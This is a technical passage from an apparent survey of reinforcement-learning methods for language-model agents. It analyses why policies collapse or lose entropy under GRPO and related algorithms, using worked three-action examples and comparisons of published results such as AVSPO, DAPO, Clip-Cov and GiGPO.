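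where $\nabla_\theta \log p$ is the change in parameters that most quickly raises the logarithm of the success probability. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is about 0.001. Nearly all of any single update then comes from which failures the model happened to sample. AVSPO can move a stuck policy away from what it has been doing, but gives it very little guidance about where to go.

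AVSPO still scored about 4 to 6 percentage points higher than GRPO, averaged over seven tests. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 accuracy was 58.6% with GRPO, 60.8% with invented rewards only in all-success groups, 63.2% with them only in all-failure groups, and 67.2% with both. AVSPO also lowered the reported ACR to between 11% and 18%. Some of that fall is puzzling, because adding rewards only to all-success groups cut their share from 15.2% to 4.2%, whereas reinforcing success should make them more common. If the count includes the invented rewards, adding them automatically accounts for part of the fall.

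The comparison also uses a weak baseline. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, five of the six models did worse after AVSPO training than before it. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 89.2% before training, 71.8% after GRPO and 77.4% after AVSPO.

Hu and colleagues use a similar trick in their phone agent, adding two fixed rewards, 0 and 1, to every group. In a group of eight successes, each attempt then gets an advantage of +0.33, and in a group of eight failures, −0.33, before a further step rescales these values. With the added rewards alone, the success rate rose from 78.3% to 79.3% on screens altered so that the agent ought to back out or stop, and fell from 64.4% to 63.8% on ordinary screens.

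### Sampling more groups instead

DAPO replaces collapsed groups by *dynamic sampling*, sampling more tasks until the batch contains only mixed groups. Unlike AVSPO, it never reinforces a success from a group with no failures. However, it requires extra sampling. At a success rate of 10%, getting a mixed group of eight takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.43) = 1.8 tries, and at 1% it takes 13.

He and colleagues compared the approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging three runs of each:

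| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | Generated attempts used | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.0% | 100% | 1.0× |
| Discard collapsed groups | 67.1% | 62.4% | 1.0× |
| DAPO's resampling | 68.3% | 54.4% | 1.8× |
| AVSPO | 74.1% | 100% | 1.0× |

GRPO's 100% is overstated because it includes collapsed groups, which enter the update but contribute nothing to it. AVSPO did best, but the comparison covers only one model on one kind of task, and AVSPO's developers ran it.

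Resampling also changes which tasks the agent trains on. The batch fills with tasks of medium difficulty, and a task that the agent always fails drops out of training until an attempt happens to succeed. A policy that has converged prematurely on its hardest tasks will therefore stay that way, even though every group used in the update provides a useful signal.

### A deadlock at the minimum reward

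The question-answering run from *CIGPO* that ended in garbled text lost its learning signal in stages. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. It had up to three turns to read documents and reply. A reply in the wrong format earned −2, and any other reply scored between 0 and 1 for word overlap with the correct answer.

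GRPO worked at first. By step 50, the average overlap score had risen from 0.25 to 0.43, and the share of replies in the wrong format had fallen from 59% to 21%. Then format failures rose again, to 90.5% at step 100 and 100% at step 150. At step 200, the logged average reward was exactly −2.000, every advantage in every group was zero, and the policy loss was 0.000. The agent was producing fragments of text in several scripts, and the logged entropy term had risen to about 4,809.

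Each group contained only two attempts, which made the deadlock much more likely. If 90.5% of replies break the format, both attempts in a pair do so 82% of the time. In groups of eight, all the attempts would break it only 45% of the time, and training on the remaining groups would still favour the correct format.

Zero advantages explain why the agent didn't recover, but not why it began to fail. At step 50 most replies still had the right format, so many groups must have contained useful differences. The run also used a reference penalty and a small entropy bonus, neither of which depends on the reward. Once the advantages had vanished, only these terms could drive the updates. *CIGPO* doesn't test whether they contributed to the breakdown.

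The proposed fix rewards the agent after each document it reads by the increase in a frozen model's log-probability of the correct answer. Two attempts that both end in a format error can still differ in what they read, so their advantages need not be zero. With this method, the overlap score reached 0.52 at step 200, and 12% of replies broke the format. The evidence comes from one run of each method. The new method also normalised rewards differently and phased in the extra reward gradually, so it isn't clear which change produced these results.

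### The Echo Trap

Wang and colleagues saw a slower breakdown in their text games. Their 0.5-billion-parameter agents at first improved on the bandit and Sokoban, then deteriorated, under both GRPO and PPO. Early in the bandit runs, the agents reasoned in varied ways about what the names of the arms might suggest. Later they repeated the same phrases and gave the same answer. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. The agent is trained on its own successful phrases, and each round makes them more dominant.

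They looked for warning signs in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. The steps they report all come from PPO runs:

| Game | Fall in reward spread | Average reward | Spike in gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | step 40 | collapsed at step 90 | step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest around step 70 | peaked at step 120 | step 170 |
| Sokoban | near step 10 | fell near step 10 | step 110 |

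Wang and colleagues found that training was unlikely to recover after a spike in the size of the gradient, the vector that determines how an update changes the parameters. In FrozenLake, the reward spread dropped 50 steps before the collapse. But the agent performed near its best between the two, so at step 40 the drop could easily have been mistaken for mastery. In Sokoban, there was no warning before the collapse.

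PPO uses a critic to compute advantages, so equal rewards within a group don't force the advantages to zero. These runs therefore show that outcomes can become less varied before a breakdown, but not that advantage collapse caused the breakdown.

StarPO-S, Wang and colleagues' stabilised method, ranks the tasks in each batch by the standard deviation of their rewards and trains the agent only on the most variable ones. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. The default setting keeps 25%, or two of the eight tasks in each batch, although Wang and colleagues caution that such heavy filtering may not suit every task. StarPO-S also adds a critic and raises the upper clipping limit, so its overall results don't isolate the effect of filtering.

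### Why low variance can do harm before it reaches zero

*RAGEN-2* offers a reason why filtering might help. It divides each update into a part that depends on the rewards and a part that doesn't. The second part contains the *regularisation* terms, which are the reference penalty and any bonus for entropy. Let $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ be the direction in which to change the parameters so that attempt $\tau$ at task $x$ becomes more likely. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the reward-dependent part is the average of $(R - \bar R)\,s$, where $\bar R$ is the task's average reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product can't be larger than the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

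$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|s\|^2 \mid x\right]}$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the first factor is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It falls from 0.5 at a success rate of 50% to 0.1 at 1%, so the upper limit on the reward's influence falls to a fifth if the second factor stays the same. The regularisation terms contain no reward, so they don't shrink with this limit. On tasks with little reward variance they can dominate the update, and they push in much the same way on every task. *RAGEN-2* uses this imbalance to explain how an agent's reasoning can drift into generic text that hardly depends on the agent's situation.

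To check this, the researchers sorted training tasks into six equal-sized buckets by reward variance and measured both parts of the gradient. The reward-dependent part grew with each step up in variance, while the regularisation part stayed flat. The paper's account of the lowest bucket is inconsistent. According to the main text, the reward-dependent part nearly vanishes there, but according to the figure's caption, it is substantial but with almost no useful signal.

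The caption's version would fit GRPO better. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the first factor of the bound, so the bound no longer shrinks as the variance falls, and the signal disappears only when the rewards in a group are exactly equal. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* shows that, if chance affects the rewards, this division also gives the random error in GRPO's update a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance. On a task where the agent almost always fails, a single lucky success produces a large update that contains little information.

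An experiment on Sokoban with a 3-billion-parameter model gives more direct evidence. The researchers ranked the tasks in each batch by reward variance and trained the agent on a different quarter in each of four runs. Success reached 21.1% with the most variable quarter and 19.5% with the next, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the two least variable quarters. Training on tasks with more varied rewards clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether regularisation held the other runs back.

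For each batch, the filter in *RAGEN-2* ranks tasks by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. In one Sokoban setup, it kept about three of the eight tasks. The table gives peak success rates for the same 3-billion-parameter model, without and with the filter. MetaMathQA contains mathematics questions, and in Countdown the agent must reach a target number by arithmetic.

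| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9% | 67.0 → 77.9% | 92.6 → 93.2% | 97.9 → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3% | 66.8 → 68.9% | 90.8 → 93.6% | 95.7 → 97.3% |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1% | 70.9 → 67.9% | 91.2 → 92.4% | 95.7 → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7% | 23.2 → 23.8% | 91.2 → 92.6% | 96.5 → 97.9% |

Filtering helped in most cases, but it lowered GRPO's success rate on FrozenLake by 3 points, and by 5 points in a second setup with 32 tasks per batch and groups of eight. *RAGEN-2* attributes this to the tasks having similar reward variance, which made the filter discard data almost at random. A useful check is to divide the standard deviation of the tasks' reward variances by the mean variance. This ratio was 0.33 in the FrozenLake case and above 1.1 in two Sokoban cases where filtering helped. FrozenLake's slippery surface also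 adds luck, so identical plans can earn different rewards. When the game was made more random, the filter's advantage lasted up to 50% randomness and disappeared at 80% and above.

The Dr. GRPO results don't fit the theory well. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the bound applies to it directly, and removing tasks dominated by regularisation should help it at least as much as the other algorithms. But it gained the least, 0.8 points on average. Either regularisation matters less than *RAGEN-2* proposes, or something else limited those runs.

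A weakness of both filtering and DAPO's resampling is that they remove the tasks the agent always fails along with those it always solves. *RAGEN-2* warns that heavy filtering may narrow what the agent explores.

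## How repeated updates concentrate probability on a few actions

A policy can also narrow while its groups earn mixed rewards, which give GRPO plenty to learn from. One cause is the softmax function, which converts the model's scores into probabilities, as a single decision with three options shows.

### A worked example with three actions

Suppose an agent faces one situation with three possible actions and fixed rewards:

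| Action | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.38 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 |

C is the best action, but a group of eight attempts contains no C with probability $0.98^8$, or 85% of the time.

The model gives each action $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and the *softmax* function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derive how one attempt changes the scores. If attempt $i$ took action $a_i$ and has advantage $A_i$, a step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta A_i(1-p_v)$ to the score of the action taken and $-\eta A_i p_v$ to the score of every other action. Averaging over a group of $G$ attempts gives

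$$\Delta z_v=\frac{\eta}{G}\Big(\sum_{i:\,a_i=v}A_i-p_v\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\Big)$$

GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the last sum vanishes. If no attempt took action $v$, the other sum is empty, so the score of $v$ doesn't change.

Its probability moves anyway, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. In a group with only A and B, the score of A rises by some amount $\delta$ and the score of B falls by the same amount. For a small $\delta$, the new probability of C is

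$$p_C'=\frac{p_C}{p_A e^{\delta}+p_B e^{-\delta}+p_C}\approx\frac{p_C}{1+\delta\,(p_A-p_B)}$$

The update reinforces A and suppresses B. C therefore loses probability whenever A is more likely than B, but would gain probability if B were sufficiently more likely than A.

The most common group has five As and three Bs. Its mean reward is 0.3125 and its standard deviation is 0.242, so each A gets an advantage of +0.77 and each B gets −1.29, which makes $\delta = 0.48\eta$. The table shows the effect of one update using this group and of one using a group that happens to include C, both with $\eta = 1$, a much larger step than in real training.

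| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 |
| After a group of five A, three B | 0.793 | 0.191 | 0.016 |
| After a group of five A, two B, one C | 0.703 | 0.271 | 0.026 |

A group that includes C raises C's probability more than a group without C lowers it. But groups without C are almost six times as common, so a small update lowers C's probability on average across all possible groups.

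Bad luck in sampling is only part of the reason. With unlimited samples, and without the division by the standard deviation, each action's score would change by $\eta p_v(r_v - J)$, where $r_v$ is the action's reward and $J = 0.32$ is the average reward. C's score would rise by $0.014\eta$, but A's would rise by $0.108\eta$ because A is much more common. Repeating this exact update would therefore lower C's probability at first, from 0.020 to just under 0.012, and C would recover only once B had almost disappeared. After that, A is rarely compared with a worse action. In a group of seven As and one C, C gets a standardized advantage of +2.65 and each A gets −0.38.

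So C's probability can recover as long as the policy still samples C. At a probability of 0.012, about 9% of groups contain C. It may not recover if noise, large steps or a longer list of bad actions pushes its probability much lower before the policy stops sampling B.

If the algorithm had no baseline and used raw rewards in place of advantages, the last sum in the update would not vanish, and C's score would itself fall in every group that lacks C but earns some reward. The bigger difference is in groups where every attempt chooses A. GRPO makes no update from such a group, whereas an update on raw rewards reinforces A and makes the next all-A group more likely. At $p_A = 0.9$, 43% of groups of eight are all A.

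The derivation treats every score as a separate number that training can set freely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, point out that this assumption fails even for a small neural network. The scores depend on the same parameters, so an update that reinforces A can also move the score of C. If the network represents A and C similarly, as it might for two commands that open neighbouring drawers, C will tend to rise with A. If C resembles B instead, it will tend to fall with B. The update also changes what the agent does in other situations. For a language model, the rule that an untried action keeps its score is therefore only a baseline, but normalisation still has the same effect.

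### The theory of early commitment

Theorists studied this problem in bandits before it came up in language models. *Beyond variance reduction* calls behaviour *committal* when an update makes the agent's recent choices more likely whatever their quality. One of its experiments used three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that pulled the best arm 0.6% of the time and the worst 88%. It compared baselines half a point below and half a point above the one that minimises noise in the updates, two shifts that add the same amount of noise. Some of 15 runs with the lower baseline ended on the second-best arm, while every run with the higher one ended on the best arm, though more slowly. An action gains probability when its reward exceeds the baseline, so a low baseline reinforces nearly every choice.

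The paper also proves that, for these three arms, the minimum-noise baseline has a positive probability of leading to a suboptimal policy, while a noisier baseline reaches the best arm with probability 1. This proof is for *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides the update to an action's score by the action's probability. For ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to GRPO, the paper proves convergence to the better of two arms. In experiments with a negative baseline, however, ordinary policy gradient could also stay near the worse arm, so the convergence proof gives little assurance of reaching the better arm within a limited training budget.

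In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) measure how fast an algorithm commits to an action. Suppose the agent happens to take the same action at every step. If the total probability of all other actions then shrinks like $1/t^{\alpha}$ after $t$ updates, $\alpha$ is the *committal rate* for that action. They prove that an algorithm can be certain to find the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action.

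The limit is 1 because of how small probabilities multiply. If the chance of trying something else at step $t$ is $1/t^2$, the chance of never doing so from step 2 onwards is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\right)=\frac{1}{2}$$

With $1/t$ in place of $1/t^2$, the product is zero, so the agent is sure to try another action eventually. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Natural policy gradient and another accelerated variant have infinite rates, and both can commit permanently to any action, including the worst.

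Mei and colleagues derive a trade-off from this. Unless an algorithm has outside information about which action is best, it either finds the best action with certainty, at a rate no faster than $1/t$, or converges faster but sometimes fails to find it. They suggest this is why the results of practical methods vary so much between random seeds, and why running several seeds and keeping the best works.

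These theorems assume a single situation, a separate score for each action, fresh samples for each update, and positive rewards without noise. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) extends part of the theory to noisy rewards, proving that natural policy gradient reaches the best action if the baseline is the policy's average reward and the step size shrinks suitably. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, even though their variance stays unbounded.

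The result is encouraging for GRPO, whose group mean estimates that same average reward. In the three-action setting, if every attempt in a group takes the same action, no score changes, even if the rewards differ by luck, because the advantages sum to zero. GRPO therefore lacks the self-reinforcement that makes natural policy gradient fail. But a low committal rate isn't sufficient for success, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero and never finds anything. None of the theorems covers clipping, division by the standard deviation or shared parameters, and we can infer little about a run of a few hundred steps from a guarantee about infinite training.

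### The covariance account of entropy loss

Researchers on language models usually track narrowing through *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. It is 0.75 for the three actions above, and the maximum for three actions is 1.10.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain how an update changes it. Raising the score of action $v$ slightly changes the entropy by $-p_v(\log p_v + H)$ per unit. Adding up the changes over all actions gives

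$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log p_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

When the update mostly raises the scores of actions that are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the three-action example, the exact update has a covariance of $0.025\eta$, so entropy falls by that amount. Rewarding A and punishing B both lower the entropy, while rewarding C raises it. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was positive through most of training.

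According to *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), entropy falls because successful attempts tend to consist of likelier tokens than failed ones. Li and colleagues measured this difference in Qwen3-4B-Base, which was consistently more confident in its successful attempts. *STARE* also proves that sampling likely tokens more often isn't enough on its own to lower entropy. If the advantages were unrelated to the tokens' probabilities, the effects of common and rare tokens on entropy would cancel on average.

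The fall then reinforces itself, because the next batch is sampled from the narrower policy. Reinforcing a rare success raises entropy, as with C in the example, but this seldom happens because such successes are seldom sampled. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, therefore goes too far in claiming that such training cannot raise action entropy without an explicit bonus.

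Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve that relates entropy to the test score $R$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, the predicted score is $-a+b$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. Their experiments covered eleven open models and three algorithms, all without a reference penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. After fitting the constants to the first 36 updates, they predicted the scores of the next 200 to within about one percentage point.

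The curve describes training without entropy control, and it doesn't show whether losing entropy caused the gains or merely accompanied them, since a model also becomes more certain as it learns the right answers. The ceiling also applies to only one training procedure and may be well below $J_{\mathrm{reach}}$, the best score the model could earn with another procedure. The team's own remedies beat ordinary GRPO while keeping far more entropy. By contrast, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training and still scored 71.0% on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

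### What dividing by the standard deviation does

For a task with success probability $p$ and a reward of 1 or 0, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the update by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 for a task the agent solves half the time and 10 for a task it solves 1% or 99% of the time. This holds for very large groups. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation can't be lower than 0.33, so the multiplier can't exceed 3.0. Averaged over groups, the multipliers for a single-step task are:

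| Success probability | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 3.0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives extra weight to hard and easy tasks. This helps a rare success spread on hard tasks, but it also speeds up the removal of whatever alternatives the policy still tries on easy ones. Both effects are weaker in small groups, and the division has no effect when all rewards in a group are equal.

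Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so GRPO pushes the policy towards A, which earns 0.5, as hard as it would if A earned 1. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, $\delta$ for the group of five As and three Bs would be $0.12\eta$ instead of $0.48\eta$. A lower learning rate could offset part of that difference. But the division multiplies this group's update by 4.1 and the update from the group with one C by only 3.3, so in this example it shifts learning slightly away from the best action.

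### How clipping holds back rare actions

Because the clipping limits are relative, a 20% limit lets a common token's probability rise from 0.60 to 0.72, a gain of 12 percentage points, but a rare token's only from 0.02 to 0.024, a gain of 0.4 points. Even if the policy sampled a rare action in every round and its probability grew by exactly 20% each time, it would need 18 rounds to get from 2% to 50%.

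*DAPO* found that the tokens clipped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DLER* (2025) found that clipped tokens also tended to occur where the model was uncertain about the next token, so the limit mostly affects points where the agent might act differently.

Clipping can change entropy even when there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards. The upper clipping limit lowered entropy, and the lower limit raised it. The lower limit keeps rare tokens in failed attempts from losing too much probability at once.

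Still, a policy can narrow without clipping. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once with eight updates per batch and once with a single update, so that clipping never acted in the second run. Entropy followed almost the same path in both runs, starting at about 0.25, dropping sharply within 50 steps and soon approaching zero. But *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that repeated updates on the same batch make the collapse worse. Both findings can hold if reusing a batch adds to a fall in entropy that would happen anyway.

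### Raising the upper clipping limit

A remedy can raise entropy without making the policy better at finding good actions. In the three-action example, a simple check is whether the remedy favours the valuable C over the worthless B.

DAPO's Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 28%, so the rise from 2% to 50% would take 14 rounds instead of 18. Clip-Higher benefits tokens in successful attempts, so it favours C over B, but only in groups that already contain C.

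On hard problems, the benefit may not appear. *POPE* (2026) argues that a successful attempt is so improbable that a few updates can't teach the model to reproduce it. Training instead raises the probability of a few scattered tokens such as "Wait" and "maybe", which tend to precede uncertain text, and lowers confidence in the usual continuations. Entropy rises, but the solution remains just as hard to find.

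*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability depend on that probability. In successful attempts, the limit is looser for rare tokens and tighter for common ones. This targets the asymmetry between rare and common tokens more directly than a uniform 28% limit, which also lets a token at 0.60 rise to 0.77. Under both methods, the model still has to sample a rare token before an update can reinforce it.

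### Entropy bonuses and reference penalties

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $\alpha$ sets its strength. It raises the probability of every action that is rare enough, whatever the action earns. In the example, a small step on the bonus alone raises B's probability by a factor of $1+0.136\eta\alpha$ and C's by $1+0.118\eta\alpha$. The worthless action, B, gains slightly more, so the bonus adds randomness, which is useful only indirectly, by keeping C in the samples until the reward can reinforce it.

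The bonus also permanently shifts which policy is optimal. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r_v/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the probabilities are 67% for C, 24% for A and 9% for B, so the agent would keep choosing a worse action in a third of its attempts. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the value in Xu and colleagues' comparison runs, the best policy is almost entirely C, but so weak a bonus may not stop the probability of C from collapsing before the agent learns to favour it. Spreading probability indiscriminately is riskier for a language model than in this three-action example, because the model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of them nonsense at any given point. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an adaptive version that adjusts $\alpha$ during training to keep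 entropy above a threshold. This prevents the bonus from becoming too weak to matter, but the bonus still does not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

With the reference penalty, the best policy is instead proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,e^{r_v/\beta}$. If the reference probabilities are those of the example and $\beta = 0.5$, this policy gives A 76%, B 18% and C 7%. The penalty can restore an action that the original model tried but training suppressed. Language models rarely produce nonsense at the start of training, so the variety this restores is better than the variety an entropy bonus adds. The penalty can't promote a good action that the original model hardly ever took, and a strong penalty also stops the reward from promoting it. Cui and colleagues found neither an entropy bonus nor a reference penalty effective against entropy collapse.

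### Restricting the tokens that cost the most entropy

Cui and colleagues instead act on the few tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. *Clip-Cov* leaves a small share of them out of the update, and *KL-Cov* applies a divergence penalty to them alone. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's page in the documentation of a training library, gives these average scores over seven mathematics tests:

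| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. The higher scores suggest that at least some of this variety was useful. But both methods mainly slow the loss of alternatives, and neither gives extra weight to actions missing from the samples.

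Clip-Cov's results elsewhere are mixed. *What Broke &amp; Why* reports that Clip-Cov held entropy in a slowly falling band from about 0.73 to 0.64 in an agent run where earlier attempts to control entropy had failed, and accuracy on questions that need a single lookup improved. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the MATH-500 accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, while its answers grew to the maximum length and stopped including a final result in the required format. Nearly every attempt then failed, so rewards within most groups were equal and Clip-Cov had no tokens to act on.

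### Steering the entropy curve

Several methods from 2026 measure and correct entropy during training. Xu and colleagues estimate how much each token in a batch will raise or lower entropy, then rescale the updates so that the two effects balance. If the entropy-lowering tokens outweigh the others by 3 to 1, the method halves their updates and multiplies the others by 1.5. It works even with a single update per batch, where Clip-Higher has no effect.

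Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained one model only on the updates that raise entropy and another only on those that lower it. The first model kept its variety but learned poorly from the reward, while the second improved quickly and then lost variety. This is strong evidence that high entropy alone does not teach a model which alternatives work. Their method, PAPO, balances the two kinds of update by shifting the weight between them according to how fast entropy is falling.

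STARE, a method from Luo and colleagues, gives extra weight to the least likely tokens in successful attempts whenever entropy drops below a target. Like Clip-Higher, this favours C over B, but it also works when clipping is inactive. They trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including agents that used tools over several turns. STARE scored 4 to 8% higher than DAPO and other methods on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and a run with a 7-billion-parameter model stayed stable for more than 5,000 steps. STARE still gives extra weight to every unlikely token in a successful attempt, including tokens that had nothing to do with the success.

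Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, controls entropy by choosing which attempts to learn from. When entropy is too low, it discards the attempts with positive advantages and trains on the failures. In their theory, suppressing a failure raises entropy if the failed attempt was likely enough, and they found that this condition holds on average in Qwen3-4B-Base. The condition doesn't hold in the three-action example, where training on B's failures alone moves most of B's lost probability to A, and both the entropy and C's probability fall.

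In the mathematics experiments, the best schedule started with high entropy and steadily reduced it to a slightly lower target. The model was 50% more likely than the baseline to solve a problem from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, in at least one of 32 attempts. This result is better evidence than an entropy curve that the model had useful alternatives, because extra attempts help only if some of them are correct.

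All these methods still learn from what the current policy samples. *Beyond variance reduction* proves that a bandit learner can escape this dependence by sampling from a separate policy that tries every action often enough and correcting the updates for the difference between the two policies. For example, if 6% of choices were uniformly random, C's probability of being sampled would stay at 2% or more however narrow the learned policy became. This wastes few samples when there are only three actions, but if an agent writes its commands token by token, most of its random choices would produce gibberish.

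## What multi-step tasks add to the narrowing

An ALFWorld agent can make up to fifty decisions in one attempt, and a better route may depend on several unusual choices in a row. If the policy makes each of three such choices 10% of the time, it takes the whole route about once in 1,000 attempts. If training halves each probability, it takes the route about once in 8,000. A modest loss of variety at each step can therefore remove an entire route from the samples.

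### One score for every command

GRPO also has to infer from a single final score which decisions mattered. Consider a simplified kitchen where an agent has five commands to find an egg, heat it and put it down. The eggs are on the countertop, and two of eight attempts succeed:

| Attempts | Commands | Reward | Advantage of each command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | look in fridge, look on countertop, take egg, heat egg, put egg down | 1 | +1.73 |
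| 3 | look on countertop, take egg, heat egg, open drawer, open drawer | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | open five drawers | 0 | −0.58 |

Looking on the countertop first is best because it saves a command. But its summed advantage is −1.73, the same as opening a drawer first, while looking in the fridge first gets +3.46. GRPO also penalizes taking and heating the egg in the three attempts that then went wrong. Those commands still total +1.73 each because both successful attempts include them too.

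Larger groups correct only some of these errors. If a wasted move doesn't affect the chance of success, its advantages average out to zero, so it becomes a habit only through sampling noise, which larger groups reduce. But an action's advantage also depends on what the agent does next. If the agent usually wanders off after going straight to the countertop, that first move will have a negative advantage on average, however large the group is. The agent may then stop making that move before it learns how to finish the task.

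### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO, the method of Feng and colleagues, adds a comparison between individual actions. Once a group of attempts is complete, the algorithm looks for states that occurred more than once, either in different attempts or within one. It collects the actions the agent took from each such state and gives each action a discounted return:

$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k$$

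Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The step advantage $A^S$ is this return minus the average return from the same state, optionally divided by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds it to the ordinary whole-attempt advantage $A^E$:

$$A=A^E+\omega A^S$$

Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1. The method needs no extra attempts, and its calculation adds about half a second to a six-minute training iteration.

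In the kitchen, five attempts reach the state where the agent holds a hot egg, if we ignore the open fridge door in two of them. Two put the egg down and succeed, while three open a drawer and fail, so GiGPO gives putting the egg down a step advantage of +1.22 and opening the drawer −0.82. All five attempts heated the egg one command earlier, so the step advantages for heating cancel out, while those for the next command favor the choice that led to success.

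GiGPO doesn't correct the opening move, though. All eight attempts start from the same state, and only those that began with the fridge have a positive return, so the fridge again gets +1.73 and the countertop −0.58. *AdaStep* (2026) traces this weakness to GiGPO's use of a single return to estimate an action's value. The average GiGPO subtracts is also unreliable in small groups and includes the action's own return. In a group of two, including that return halves the true difference on average.

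Discounting helps GiGPO distinguish wasted moves from useful ones. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a shopping agent opens the wrong product, goes back to the search results and opens the right one. In another attempt, it goes to the next page of results and fails. If the agent buys the right product immediately after opening it and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the returns are 0.95 for opening the right product, 0.86 for opening the wrong one and 0 for going to the next page. These returns rank the three actions correctly, but the return for opening the wrong product is still above the average of 0.60, so GiGPO reinforces that click as well.

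GiGPO cannot rank the actions taken from a state when the state occurs only once or when all the returns from it are equal, as *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the step-level groups contained a single action. States that look the same can also follow different histories. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) argues that this can bias the comparison, because the agent's prompt includes some of that history.

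A narrow policy also limits learning, because comparing eight copies of the same action gives no information about the alternatives. Late in ALFWorld training, most states occurred six to eight times per group of eight attempts. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a coherent policy, which fits the agent's success rate of over 80%. On tasks the agent still fails, the same pattern could come from a frozen policy.

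GiGPO still performed much better than GRPO. On ALFWorld, it reached about 86% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 90% with the 7-billion-parameter model, each about 13 percentage points above GRPO. On WebShop, the gains were up to 10.6 and 9.1 points, respectively.

### Judging each step separately

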